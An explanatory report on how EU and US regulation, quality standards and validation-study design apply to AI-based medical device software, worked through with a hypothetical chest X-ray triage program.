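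The notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of the MDR assessment, so the maker does not need a second assessor or a second CE mark. The burden comes from the requirements themselves, which the table compares with the MDR. The table follows the amended text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Duty in the AI Act | What the MDR already requires | What is new for the maker |
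|---|---|---|
| Risk management | A full risk management system | Risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, as well as to health |
| Quality management | A full system, audited by the notified body | Written procedures for collecting, labelling and managing data |
| Technical documentation | A detailed file | Training methods, design choices and the origin of the data, in the same file |
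| Data governance | No specific rules on training data | Training, validation and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the maker must look for bias |
| Logging | No general duty | The system must automatically record events while it runs |
| Human oversight | Safe and usable design | Users must be able to understand the system's limits, resist automation bias and override it |
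| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Proof of performance and of IT security | Declared accuracy measures, and protection against attacks on the training data or the model |
| Incident reporting | Reports of serious incidents | For devices, only breaches of fundamental rights protections |

The rows on risk, quality and documentation largely repeat the MDR, and the Act lets a maker add the AI material to its existing systems and files. The data rules are the main addition. They cover the choice of training data, which a device regulator usually judges only by its results. A notified body applying the MDR alone would ask whether the X-ray program finds collapsed lungs in the intended patients. Under the AI Act it must also ask how the company chose its training images and whether they suit the places where hospitals will use the program. The maker of a product trained mostly on Indian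 data, as qXR-PTX-PE was, would need to explain why that data suits European hospitals.

To check for bias, a company may need data that European privacy law strictly protects, such as patients' ethnic origin. The 2026 amendments allow using such data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and the company must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias.

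The AI Act also places duties directly on hospitals, which it calls deployers. They must follow the system's instructions for use, assign competent staff to oversee it, monitor how it runs and keep any logs they control for at least six months. The MDR mainly regulates manufacturers and sellers, so these duties are new for most hospitals.

### The dispute over who should regulate AI devices

Annex I of the AI Act lists, in two sections, the product laws to which the Act's high-risk rules connect. For products under the laws in Section A, which include the MDR, both the AI Act and the product law apply directly. For products under the laws in Section B, such as aircraft and cars, only a few of the Act's articles apply directly, and the Commission has to write corresponding requirements into the product laws instead. The section that covers medical devices therefore determines whether their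 makers must comply with two laws or one.

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In late 2025 the Commission proposed the "Digital Omnibus on AI", a package of amendments that tied the date to the availability of standards and other support, with 2 August 2028 as the latest date. *Updates on the Medical Device Regulation*, by the law firm FGvW, criticised this mechanism for making planning difficult, since only the final deadline was firm.

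On 16 December 2025 the Commission published a separate proposal to revise the MDR, COM(2025) 1023. It would ease Rule 11 and move medical devices from Section A to Section B. E-HEALTH-COM (2026), a German trade magazine, reported that ZVEI, the association of Germany's electrical and digital industry, supported the plan because the MDR would then describe the entire conformity assessment for a device with AI.

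The European Parliament went further on 26 March 2026. In its amendments to the AI omnibus, it voted to move the product laws in Section A, including the MDR, to Section B, according to *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*, a summary by the Portuguese technology institute IPN. It also replaced the conditional date with a fixed one, 2 August 2028. Negotiations with the Council failed on 28 April but succeeded on the night of 6 May, when Parliament gave up most of the move. Medical devices stayed in Section A. Industrial machinery moved to Section B after sustained pressure from Germany, according to MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026).

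Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 put the agreement into law on 8 July and entered into force on 27 July. For makers of AI devices, it changed five things:

- The high-risk duties apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.
- By 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt acts that limit particular AI Act duties where a product law already gives equal or better protection. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, a law firm briefing, notes that the framework remains a dual one even so.
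- The Commission must publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on fitting the Act's requirements into existing risk and quality systems.
- Notified bodies designated under product laws may assess high-risk AI under certain conditions for 18 months from 27 July 2026, before they have a designation under the AI Act.
- Companies may test high-risk AI devices in real conditions outside the official test programmes, subject to safeguards and to the MDR's own rules on clinical studies.

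The Commission's new power to remove duplication covers the duties of providers, importers and distributors. It does not cover the article on deployers, so the Commission cannot use it to reduce hospitals' duties.

The 18-month period for notified bodies ends in January 2028, about half a year before the duties apply. It helps companies that want an early assessment, but any notified body that wants to work on AI devices after it ends will need an AI Act designation. Each designation specifies which types of AI system and underlying technologies the body is competent to assess, so a body could be qualified for devices in general but lack the right scope for a particular model. The amendments provide for a single application and assessment procedure to spare notified bodies a second, separate wait.

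A company that lawfully sells at least one unit of a product model before 2 August 2028 may also keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. If certification takes 18 months, the maker of the X-ray program would have to apply by about February 2027 to benefit. The exemption would then give it a reason to delay improving the program, even though machine-learning software may need retraining.

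### The arguments for one law and for two

Industry's main complaint is duplication. A maker would have to show one notified body that it manages risk, documents its design and runs a quality system under two laws with different wording, and then update both sets of evidence when either law changes. In its German lobby register entry, *AI-Act für Medizinprodukte mit MDR verzahnen, MDR als lex specialis bestätigen* (2026), the German medical technology association BVMed asked for the MDR to take precedence over the AI Act and for 24 more months of transition. It got 12 more months, but the MDR was not given precedence.

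The second complaint concerns harmonised standards, which are technical documents that the EU recognises. A company that follows one is presumed to meet the law. Without one, the company has to work out what "sufficiently representative" data means and hope that its notified body agrees. In the amending regulation, EU legislators acknowledged that late standards and late preparation by national authorities had made the burden heavier than expected, and they gave this as the reason for the delay.

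Industry is not asking for the AI rules to be removed. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argues that Parliament's March position kept the high-risk requirements for devices and changed only the law through which companies would meet them.

The argument for keeping devices under the Act is that the MDR leaves gaps. Regulation 2026/1744 lists the risks specific to AI as bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, attacks by third parties and lack of transparency, and describes the Act as complementing product law "without duplicating" it. The first three rows of the table show that the Act and the MDR do overlap, and the same regulation provides for removing overlaps. But the argument holds for training data, because the MDR has no detailed rules on it. If devices left the Act before such rules were added to the MDR, notified bodies would have no specific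 legal requirement to enforce on training data.

A transfer need not leave that gap. For machinery, the regulation obliges the Commission to write the corresponding AI requirements into machinery law in time for them to apply by 2 August 2028. The main disagreement over devices is whether the MDR proposal contains an equally firm obligation. Several governments told the Council that they support a single framework, but some wanted to expand the Commission's powers under the proposal to set AI requirements for devices. Patients would lose little from a transfer with binding rules on data and oversight, and companies would avoid a good deal of paperwork. But if the transfer only allowed the Commission to write such rules later, patients would have less protection until it did.

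The TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's technical inspection companies, opposes the reform's lighter checks. In July 2026 it published an open letter against cutting unannounced audits and other controls, as reported in its *Medizinprodukte*. Some TÜV companies are notified bodies and earn money from these assessments, so the association, like the manufacturers, has an interest in the outcome. The Bundesärztekammer, the German Medical Association, asked in 2022 for a revision of the MDR and supports the proposal's aims, with reservations on particular points.

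### How much the new Rule 11 would change

COM(2025) 1023 would make class I the default for medical software and reserve the higher classes for software whose output concerns more serious situations. Lawyers disagree about how much this would change.

On one reading, the change is large. Today a program that informs a diagnosis starts in class IIa and can only move up. Under the proposal it would start in class I and move up only because of the patient's condition. Makers of software for mild or stable conditions could then certify it themselves. Their software would also leave the AI Act's high-risk category, which depends on third-party assessment, so they would gain from the new Rule 11 even if devices stayed in Section A.

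On the other reading, the exceptions would cover most diagnostic software. Companies mostly build it for diseases that can get seriously worse, and a cautious notified body or national authority could treat nearly any of these as a serious situation. Much software would then stay in class IIa or above, and companies would have to argue about new undefined terms after years of learning to interpret the old ones.

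The difference depends on how authorities would interpret "serious", and probably nobody will know that until the Medical Device Coordination Group publishes examples, as it did for the present rule. A program that grades acne from photographs could gain. The X-ray program would not, because a collapsed lung can kill, so its maker should plan for a notified body on either reading.

### Where the revision stands in December 2026

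The revision is not law, and the present Rule 11 still applies. On 3 December 2026 Parliament's public health committee adopted its position, which largely keeps the Commission's proposal with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients, which suggests that the committee kept some form of the move out of the Act. MedTech Europe had said in May, after losing the argument over the omnibus, that it would press its case in the MDR revision.

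National governments reached their own agreement on 8 December at a meeting of health ministers (Chronicle.lu, *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO*, 2026). Their text keeps a requirement to renew certificates. The drug makers' association Pharma Deutschland criticised this requirement in *MDR-Reform* but welcomed other improvements. The full Parliament aims to vote early in 2027 and must then negotiate a common text with the governments.

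The maker of the X-ray program therefore has to prepare for the AI Act's duties, which apply from August 2028, without knowing whether it will meet them under the Act or under a revised MDR. Most of the preparation would be useful under either. The company will need records of where its training images came from, who labelled them and which patients they represent, and it cannot wait for the legislators to finish before collecting them.

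## Keeping the records a quality system demands

Three international standards determine most of what the company must document before it applies in either market. ISO 13485 covers how a device maker runs its business, ISO 14971 how it manages risk, and IEC 62304 how it develops and maintains software. Their drafters had conventional products in mind. Granlund, Stirbu and Mikkonen (2024), in *Towards regulatory compliant lifecycle for AI-based medical devices in EU*, argue that the European rules thoroughly cover medical software in general but fall short on considerations specific to AI.

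### ISO 13485 and the new US rule

ISO 13485 requires a company to write procedures for its work and keep evidence that staff followed them. *Fostering reproducibility, reusability, and technology transfer in health informatics* (Hauschild, Eick and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes documents, which describe what people plan to do, from records, which describe what happened. A company can revise a document but should never alter a stored record.

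A quality system's procedures cover staff training, suppliers, complaints, internal audits and the correction of faults. For each product, the team must document the development plan, requirements, design, verification and validation results, and the reasons for later changes.

*Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) replaced most of the FDA's own quality rule with ISO 13485, effective 2 February 2026. The agency considers the old and new requirements substantially similar, so established companies did not have to start again. The eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), which is continuously updated online, applies the design requirements to every class II and class III device and to any class I device automated with software, so even low-risk medical software is subject to them. A device whose maker breaks the rule is legally "adulterated", and the FDA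 can act against the product and the people responsible even if nobody has found a fault with the device.

The FDA's question-and-answer page, *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026), confirms that inspectors may now read internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, including records from before the change. The old rule did not let inspectors see these records. The agency reasons that manufacturers already show them to other regulators. A company with an ISO 13485 certificate still has to admit FDA inspectors, and the FDA neither requires nor issues such certificates.

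### ISO 14971 and IEC 62304

ISO 14971 requires a team to list the ways its product could hurt someone, estimate how severe and how likely each harm is, and decide which risks need reducing. The team then has to check that each risk control is in place and works. For the X-ray program, the list would include a missed collapse, a false flag that delays another patient, and a crash that leaves a radiologist thinking there are no urgent images.

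IEC 62304 requires the software team to write a development plan, requirements, an overall design, test results and a record of every version and known problem. It also governs maintenance after release. The amount of paperwork depends on the software's safety class, which is A if a failure cannot injure anyone, B if it could cause a minor injury, and C if it could cause a serious injury or death. The team must assume that the software will fail when choosing the class, and only controls outside the software can lower it. A tension pneumothorax can kill if its diagnosis is delayed, so the X-ray program belongs in class C unless its maker can show that the radiologist's reading of every image is a sufficient control.

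Neither standard is legally required, but reviewers generally expect companies to follow both. They do not replace validation. According to its abstract (IEC, 2006), IEC 62304 does not cover validation or final release, even when the device consists entirely of software.

Learned models fit ISO 14971 better than they fit IEC 62304. A risk analysis needs failure rates, and a maker can measure how often a model misses a collapsed lung. qXR-PTX-PE missed 11 of 201, or about 5%. By contrast, nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a conventional program contains an undiscovered bug.

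IEC 62304 dates from 2006 and was amended in 2015. According to Johner Institute, a German consultancy, the first committee draft of the second edition drew almost 1,500 comments, and the final version may not appear until 2029. According to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), the draft would replace the three safety classes with two levels of rigour. Until the second edition is published, companies have to fit machine learning models into the existing text.

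### A traceability table for the X-ray program

The central document in a device file is often a table that links each user need to a requirement, a part of the design, a test and a risk control. The invented company's table might begin like this.

| User need | Requirement | Part of the design | Test | Risk control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent images come up first | A flagged image reaches the top of the reading list within two minutes | Code that orders the list | Send images at the busiest expected rate and time them | The screen shows a warning if the queue stalls |
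| The program stays within its intended use | The program does not analyse images of patients under 18 | Code that checks the recorded age | Send images with recorded ages of 17, 18 and 19 | Unanalysed images keep their usual place, with a notice |
| An unflagged image does not look safe | The screen never marks an image as normal | Display code | Inspect every screen, then watch radiologists use it | Instructions explain that the program can miss a collapse |
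| The program finds collapsed lungs | The program flags at least 90% of collapsed lungs and at most 10% of other images | The whole trained model | Run it on X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training data | A radiologist reads every image |

A reviewer can check the row on age by finding the line of code that compares the patient's age with 18. The last row can be traced only to the trained model as a whole, because no written requirement corresponds to any particular weight.

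Writing more detailed requirements helps only partly. The company could add one about skin folds that resemble the edge of a lung, test the model on images that contain them and add more such images to the training data. It could then write specific entries in every column except the design column, where the entry would still be "the whole trained model".

The company can formally comply by treating the model as a single software unit, because IEC 62304 lets the maker decide how far to divide a program. But for class C software, the standard also requires a detailed design for each unit. Johner Institute finds this odd even for ordinary software, since a unit is by definition a part the maker has chosen not to divide further. For a neural network, the detailed design would describe the arrangement of its layers, which reveals almost nothing about what it will output for a given X-ray.

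### What the company records instead

Device engineers often experiment outside the quality system and write formal specifications only when a prototype works. This is lawful because a reviewer can judge the finished design without knowing how the team reached it. NSF's *Challenges at the Intersection of Medical Device Software and Machine Learning* argues that the practice is unsafe for learned models, whose behaviour depends on choices made during the experiments. NSF sells consulting on this problem, but its reasoning holds, because a learned model has no readable design from which a reviewer could recover those choices.

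For the X-ray program, the records would cover:

- **Data sources:** which hospitals and X-ray machines the images came from, over what dates, and which images the team left out and why.
- **Labelling:** who decided whether each image showed a collapsed lung, what instructions they followed and how they settled disagreements.
- **Splits:** which patients' images the team used for training, for tuning and for the final test.
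- **Training runs:** the code, settings and results of each run, including the models that the team rejected.
- **Versions:** an identifier that ties each released model to its data, code and test report.

Image collections are usually too large for the version-control tools used for code. *Towards Regulatory-Compliant MLOps* (Granlund, Stirbu and Mikkonen, 2021) describes a common solution, storing the location and limits of the data with the code that transformed them. It also recommends keeping failed experiments, because they help justify the choice of the final model. The company should store the weights as well, since repeating a training run does not always give exactly the same model.

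Suppose hospitals report that the program often misses collapsed lungs in newly arrived patients, though it did well in testing. One possible cause is that many of its training images showed patients already being treated with a chest drain, and the model learned to recognise the drain. With good records, an engineer can count the images with drains, identify which hospitals sent them and correct the balance of the training data. Without those records, the company can see that the program fails but not why, and can't show under ISO 14971 that its correction addresses the cause.

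The records show how the company made the model but not why the model flagged one patient and not another, so they are a weaker substitute for a traceable design. Reviewers have to infer the rest from tests.

In 2021 the FDA and its counterparts in Canada and the United Kingdom published ten general principles for good machine learning practice, and an international forum of device regulators adopted a revised version in 2025. Several bear directly on the records above. Developers should use data that represent the intended patients, keep training and test sets independent, and determine the correct answers by the best available methods. They should also follow sound software engineering and security practices, involve people with different expertise throughout, and fit the model's design to the available data and the intended use. The remaining principles concern testing under clinically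 relevant conditions, the combined performance of the clinician and the program, clear information for users, and monitoring after release.

The principles are not binding and set no thresholds. They call for independent test data but don't specify whether images from a different year at the same hospital are independent enough. More detailed guidance is arriving piecemeal. Johner Institute's *Regulatory requirements for medical devices with machine learning* lists a technical specification, ISO/TS 24971-2, on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, but no machine-learning standard that the EU has harmonised under the MDR. *Reviewing IEC 62304 and ISO 5338 for the Medical Device Software Development* compares IEC 62304 with ISO 5338, which covers the life cycle of AI systems, and identifies 11 AI-specific tasks to add, along with whole processes for data engineering and knowledge acquisition.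 The FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025, and its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the B-list of lower priorities.

### Libraries and models from other people

Almost nobody builds a machine learning model from scratch. The X-ray program would probably use open-source libraries and might start from a model that another organisation had trained on millions of ordinary photographs.

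IEC 62304 calls such components software of unknown provenance, or SOUP, meaning that the device maker lacks adequate records of how someone else developed them. The maker may use SOUP but has to identify each item and its version, state what it must do in the product, check its published list of known faults and consider what would happen if it failed. The maker remains responsible for these components, including open-source libraries maintained by volunteers who have no obligation to it.

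The same library may need separate treatment in development and in the product. It is SOUP when the X-ray program runs in a hospital, but a development tool when engineers use it to train the model. NSF points out that IEC 62304 doesn't cover the library as a development tool, because in that role it never becomes part of the device. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021), a survey, states that companies must still validate such tools, including software for labelling and preparing data. They have little guidance on how to do it.

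*Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems* (2021) proposes treating a third-party model as SOUP (software of unknown provenance), whether the product includes it as a library, calls it as an outside service or loads it as a data file. The maker should document at least the model's input data, algorithm and output, test it within the product on a validation data set if one is available, and check it for security weaknesses.

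This works well for a model that the company uses unchanged. It works less well if the company trains the model further on its own X-rays, which is usually why it obtained the model. Further training changes the original weights, so nobody can test the borrowed component separately. If the original developer trained the model on a public collection of chest X-rays and the company unknowingly draws test images from the same collection, the test may overstate the model's performance. A company that cannot find out what data the developer used should test on images it collected itself.

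### Research models that arrive without records

Many medical models begin in universities and hospitals, where people have little reason to keep these records. Hauschild and colleagues describe small teams on temporary contracts, often with one person to a project, whose careers depend on publishing new methods. A company that takes over such a project typically keeps the idea and discards the code and documents, then has to understand the method, train its staff and create the development records itself. Hauschild and colleagues think full ISO 13485 compliance is probably beyond a research group's means, and they recommend a reduced quality system that covers at least document storage, planning and risk.

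A well-documented case is Oravizio, a Finnish program that estimates a patient's risk of infection, repeat surgery or death after a hip or knee replacement. Solita, a software company, developed it with a hospital that had more than 30,000 patient records in various formats, some in retired computer systems. Solita had a certified quality system for software, but the machine learning began as a research project that the partners only later decided to turn into a commercial product.

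Data scientists prepared the data, chose the variables and trained the model largely by hand, using some scripts on their own machines, inside a closed hospital network that the product developers could not access. They kept the scripts in a shared version-control system but handed over the trained model through a network drive. After the first release, Granlund and colleagues looked for gaps in the process that could block the product under the MDR. They designed an automatic pipeline to check incoming data, retrain the model inside the hospital, compare it with the previous version and write the validation report.

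Oravizio obtained its CE mark despite a partly manual process. The team was small and worked closely together, and it had deliberately chosen a model whose results it could explain. Granlund worked for Solita, so the account may be more favorable than an outsider's, though it discusses the weaknesses openly. The more lasting problem was updating the product. Retraining on 45,000 records improved the models somewhat, but the team had to repeat the manual work for each such improvement until the company automated it.

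The time lost is much harder to measure. In 2018 Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and Google's AI company DeepMind published a system that assessed retinal scans about as well as leading specialists. DeepMind acknowledged at the time that the research still had to become a product and pass trials and regulatory approval. In *The human driving AI in ophthalmology* (Jones, 2025), Pearse Keane, the ophthalmologist who led the collaboration, said the algorithm was still not in routine use six years later. He explained that developers have to rewrite experimental code until "every line of code is reliable and documented". But he also cited the need for clinical studies in several regions, legal liability, distribution and the lack of a clear way to charge for the product, so the missing records account for an unknown part of the six years.

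### Computer software assurance

For years many device makers validated the software that runs their factories and quality systems with step-by-step test scripts and screenshots of the results, even for simple programs. The FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) lets them match the effort to the risk. It replaces the section on such software in the agency's 2002 validation guidance. The agency issued a draft in September 2022 and a final version on 24 September 2025, then replaced that version on 3 February 2026. The new version mainly aligns the text with the new quality rule, according to Medmarc's *FDA’s Software Assurance Guidance Emphasizes Risk Management*. The guidance does not apply to the X-ray program, which is itself a device.

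The company first identifies the purpose of each software function, then asks whether a foreseeable failure could cause a quality problem that endangers patients. If so, the function poses a "high process risk", and the testing should reflect the possible harm to the patient. Otherwise a lighter check is enough.

The FDA gives the example of a program that automatically orders materials and delivers them to the production line. If a qualified employee checks the materials before use, the risk is not high, because a mix-up should do no harm. The risk is high if the software also does that check, since a mix-up could then reach a patient.

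For high-risk functions, companies may choose scripted tests with written steps and expected results. For others, they may let an experienced tester explore the software freely or try likely errors. The record should contain the intended use, the risk analysis, a description of the tests, any problems, a conclusion, and the tester's name and the date. The FDA gives a short example for a spreadsheet that charts defects. The tester typed text into a number field and got an error, the manufacturer restricted the field to numbers, and the repeat test passed. The agency also prefers software-generated logs to screenshots and paper copies.

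The guidance explicitly covers AI and machine-learning tools, so a company could apply it to a model that sorts customer complaints. The FDA generally doesn't consider automated logging and tracking of complaints high-risk, but it does consider automated tracking of data that the maker deems essential to safety high-risk. The model's risk would thus depend largely on its role. A sorting error would slow staff down if they read every complaint anyway, but it could hide an injury if they read only the complaints that the model marks as serious.

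Testing by free exploration suits a spreadsheet better than a learned model, which can work on most inputs and fail on a few. If the complaints model misfiles 3% of messages, a tester who tries 20 messages has a 54% chance of seeing no mistakes. To be confident in the model, a company would need to test it on a larger sample of past complaints with known answers, even where the guidance would allow less.

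Such uncertainty discourages companies. For *Engineering Data Architectures for AI/ML Integration in Regulated Manufacturing* (2026), Shubina, Ranti and colleagues interviewed 20 specialists at six organisations in the drug and device industries in 2025. The specialists said that they were unsure how to validate AI, that their data was scattered and that they had to document every step in handling it. Several companies were trying AI in product development, maintenance planning and paperwork, but said that using it in critical production processes was not yet a priority.

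## Proving that the model works

A company's records show how it built a model, but a reviewer needs test results to find out how well the model works. The maker of the X-ray program would run a validation study. It would collect chest X-rays the program has never processed, have experts decide which ones show a collapsed lung, run the program on all of them and count its errors.

### The claim

The company first writes down what it intends to prove, in this case that the program flags at least 90% of collapsed lungs and at most 10% of other images. The share of collapsed lungs it flags is its sensitivity, and the share of other images it leaves unflagged is its specificity. The company needs both figures because a program that flagged every image would have a sensitivity of 100% but be useless.

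The FDA gives its fullest advice on validation studies in a draft guidance document, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). It recommends that companies fix the success criteria, sample size and statistical method before the study starts, because a company that sees the results first can pick whichever measure or threshold makes the model look best.

The FDA also generally rejects a main result that ignores sampling error. It expects a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that 95% of such ranges would contain the true value if the study were repeated many times. The company usually passes if the lower end of the range is above its target. qXR-PTX-PE, the similar product that missed 11 of 201 collapsed lungs, had a sensitivity of 94.5%, with a range of roughly 91% to 98%, which would support a claim of at least 90%. A company that found 52 of 55 collapsed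 lungs would report the same sensitivity, but its range would start at about 89%, too low to support that claim.

### Deciding which patients have a collapsed lung

To count errors, the company needs a correct answer for every image. The FDA calls this the reference standard and defines it as the "best available representative truth" about each patient. For chest X-rays, it usually comes from expert readers. Three radiologists might label each image without seeing each other's answers or the program's, and the majority would decide. The FDA wants to know how many readers took part, what qualifications and instructions they had, what information they saw about the patient, how often they disagreed and how they settled disagreements.

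Small labelling errors can badly distort the result when a condition is rare. Suppose a study has 6,950 images, of which 139 show a collapsed lung, and the program flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. If a single reader wrongly labels 1% of the other 6,811 images as collapsed lungs, the study gains about 68 false cases. If the program flags 10% of these too, its measured sensitivity drops from 90% to about 64%. If three readers made such errors independently, a majority would agree on a wrong label for only about two images. In practice their errors are not independent, because the same skin fold can mislead all three.

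A CT scan would be a better reference because it shows small collapses that an X-ray can miss. But hospitals scan only some of these patients, often the sicker ones, so a study limited to scanned patients would represent the ordinary reading list poorly.

### Test images from other hospitals

The international principles on good machine learning practice call for independent test data without specifying how independent the data must be. In its draft, the FDA says that test images should generally come from different hospitals than the development data, and that the developers should have no access to them. The company should also identify the version of the model that it tested and explain any difference from the version it plans to sell.

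Testing a model on new patients from the same hospital is not enough to prove that it works, because it may have learned a shortcut, such as recognising chest drains, that also works on their images. The FDA gives the example of skin cancer photographs in which a ruler appears beside the tumours. A model that has learned to recognise the ruler will pass if rulers also appear beside the tumours in the test photographs. The X-ray program could learn a similar shortcut if a hospital took its collapsed-lung images on a portable machine in the emergency department and its normal ones on a fixed machine in the outpatient clinic.

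A model can perform much worse at new hospitals than its developer expects. The Epic Sepsis Model, which more than half of US hospitals had installed, missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues cite this example in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), their review of the evidence behind authorised devices.

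The FDA considers a single test site generally inadequate and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. The sites should be of different types, such as a large academic hospital and a community hospital. A company may include foreign data but must explain how the patients and their medical care compare with those in the United States. The FDA warns that AI devices may need a higher proportion of US data than other devices because they are more sensitive to accidental patterns. This affects many companies, since Almarie and colleagues found that applicants from outside the United States obtained 58% of the 2024 authorisations.

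### How many images

The number of images depends mainly on the number of collapsed lungs among them. Suppose the company expects a sensitivity of 90% and wants to estimate it to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. The usual formula is:

n = 1.96² × 0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 0.05² = 138.3

The 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence level, 0.90 × 0.10 measures how much a yes-or-no result varies when the chance of "yes" is 90%, and 0.05 is the margin of error. Rounding up gives 139 positive cases. If 2% of chest X-rays show a collapsed lung, the company must collect about 6,950 consecutive scans (139 ÷ 0.02) to find that many positive cases.

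| Goal, if the true sensitivity is 90% | Positive cases | Consecutive scans at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate to within 10 points | 35 | 1,750 |
| Estimate to within 5 points | 139 | 6,950 |
| Estimate to within 3 points | 385 | 19,250 |
| Estimate to within 5 points in each of five equal subgroups | 695 | 34,750 |
| An 80% chance of proving that sensitivity exceeds 85% | about 363 | about 18,150 |

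The 139 cases are enough to estimate the sensitivity but often too few to show that it exceeds a promised threshold. If the company promises a sensitivity above 85% and the true figure is 90%, a study with 139 cases will fail about half the time, because chance alone can push the lower end of the confidence interval below 85%. The FDA therefore asks for a sample size that gives the study adequate power, meaning a good chance of success if the product is as good as the company believes.

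The calculation also assumes one image per patient. A patient with a collapsed lung may have an X-ray every day for a week, and seven images of one collapse provide much less information than images of seven patients. The FDA warns that a company that ignores such repeats will report too narrow a range.

The definition of a positive case can matter more than any of this. The X-ray program would most benefit patients whose collapse is urgent and unexpected. In the study by Huang and colleagues, only about one radiograph in 3,000 showed such a collapse. At that rate, the company would need more than 400,000 consecutive scans to collect 139 of them. It might be tempted to count every collapse instead, including those the hospital already knows about and is treating.

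### Subgroups

A program that does well on average can still do badly for some patients. The FDA recommends reporting results separately by sex, age, race, ethnicity, severity of disease, hospital and brand of equipment, among other factors. A company that wants the same precision within each of five equal subgroups, such as age bands, as in the whole sample needs a sample five times as large, or larger still if the subgroups are unequal. If one brand of X-ray machine produced only a tenth of the images, the company would need about 69,500 consecutive scans to find 139 collapsed lungs from that brand.

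Unless a company makes a specific claim about a subgroup, the FDA asks only for a reasonable number of patients in each group for meaningful results. With 20 positive cases in a group, the margin of error is about 13 points, so the study could reveal a severe failure but would probably miss a moderate one.

### Adding extra positive cases

Of the 6,950 images, the 6,811 without a collapsed lung would establish the specificity to within 0.7 percentage points, far more precisely than needed. Companies therefore often enrich the test set by searching hospital archives for images of collapsed lungs and adding a limited number of other images. With 139 of each, or 278 images in total, the X-ray program's maker could estimate both sensitivity and specificity to within 5 points.

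If three radiologists each spend a minute on every scan, labelling 278 scans takes about 14 hours of their combined time, compared with about 350 hours for 6,950 scans. The qXR-PTX-PE test set was evidently enriched, since about a third of its 613 scans showed a collapsed lung.

Enriching a test set with positive cases makes a program's flags look more reliable than they would be in practice. If half the test images show a collapse, a program with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is right 90% of the time when it flags an image. In a hospital where 2% of scans show a collapse, the same program would produce 18 correct flags and 98 false ones per 1,000 scans, so only 16% of its flags would be right. The company can correct for this arithmetically if it knows the true prevalence.

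A biased choice of test cases is harder to correct for. A search of radiologists' reports finds only the collapsed lungs that a radiologist noticed and named, which tend to be the obvious ones. The misses in the study by Huang and colleagues suggested that the less obvious ones are harder for a program too. Suppose a quarter of collapses in practice are small, and the program finds 70% of those and 97% of the others. Its true sensitivity is 90%, but if only 5% of the collapses in the test set are small, its measured sensitivity will be 96%.

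The choice of images without a collapse can skew the test in the same way. If the company picks clean, normal X-rays and leaves out patients with skin folds or other lung diseases, the program will produce fewer false flags in the test than in the hospital. A careful company would take every collapse recorded at each hospital over a fixed period, draw the other images from the same machines and wards, and report results separately for small and large collapses.

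A test can also lose difficult cases when the program rejects them. Many products do not analyse images that they rate as poor quality, and the FDA points out that some of these may be good images of difficult cases. It recommends a worst-case calculation that counts every rejected image as an error. If the X-ray program rejected 10 of the 139 collapses and found 117 of the other 129, its maker could report a sensitivity of 91%, but the worst-case figure would be 84%.

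### Radiologists working with the program

These tests measure the program by itself, but doctors who use it may ignore correct flags or pay less attention to images it doesn't flag. A reader study compares radiologists' interpretations of the same images with and without the program. According to the FDA, reader studies are typically the main evidence for products that help clinicians make decisions about medical images. For a product that acts more independently, the program's own accuracy matters more.

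The X-ray program reorders the list by itself, so its maker would probably rely mainly on accuracy and speed. A reader study would still show how the flags affect radiologists, which an accuracy test can't. The company might ask twelve radiologists to read the same 300 images twice, several weeks apart, with half using the flags the first time and the other half the second time. It would measure how soon they opened each collapsed-lung image and how many collapses they missed in images the program hadn't flagged.

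The program's effect on waiting times can be estimated in advance. In a backlog of 200 scans, four would show a collapsed lung, and the program would flag about 23 scans, mostly wrongly. A flagged patient would have about 11 scans ahead of hers, compared with about 100 if the list were in random order. A patient whose collapsed lung the program missed would have about 111. Most patients with a collapsed lung would therefore have their scans read much sooner, and a few slightly later, provided that radiologists read the unflagged scans as carefully as before. Only a test with radiologists can show whether they do.

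The choice of readers can also affect a study's results. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, 2025) cites a study of radiologists who read chest X-rays with AI assistance. The strongest readers remained strong, but the weakest did not necessarily improve. A reader study that recruits only specialists from a leading hospital may therefore be a poor guide to results elsewhere.

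### The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025

The FDA's recommendations on test design are part of a longer document about the whole life of an AI device. The agency wants a company's application to describe the device and its users, the screens and labelling, the risks, the data, the model and its training, the validation results and the protection against cyberattack. It recommends describing the model in enough detail for a competent specialist to build an equivalent one. It also proposes a public summary and gives an example of a "model card", a short standard description of a model for its users.

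Under the draft, the company should also have a plan to detect and respond to changes in patients, input data, user behaviour and accuracy after release. Most 510(k) applicants can choose whether to include the plan in their application, but the FDA may require one for a new type of device or as a condition of premarket approval.

FDA guidance is not binding. The word "should" in it marks a recommendation, and a company may use another method that satisfies the law. But few companies would want to find out during a review whether their own method is good enough, so even draft guidance influences what they do. In *AI may make your device more efficient*, the law firm Hyman, Phelps & McNamara warned device makers that design documentation would take them longer.

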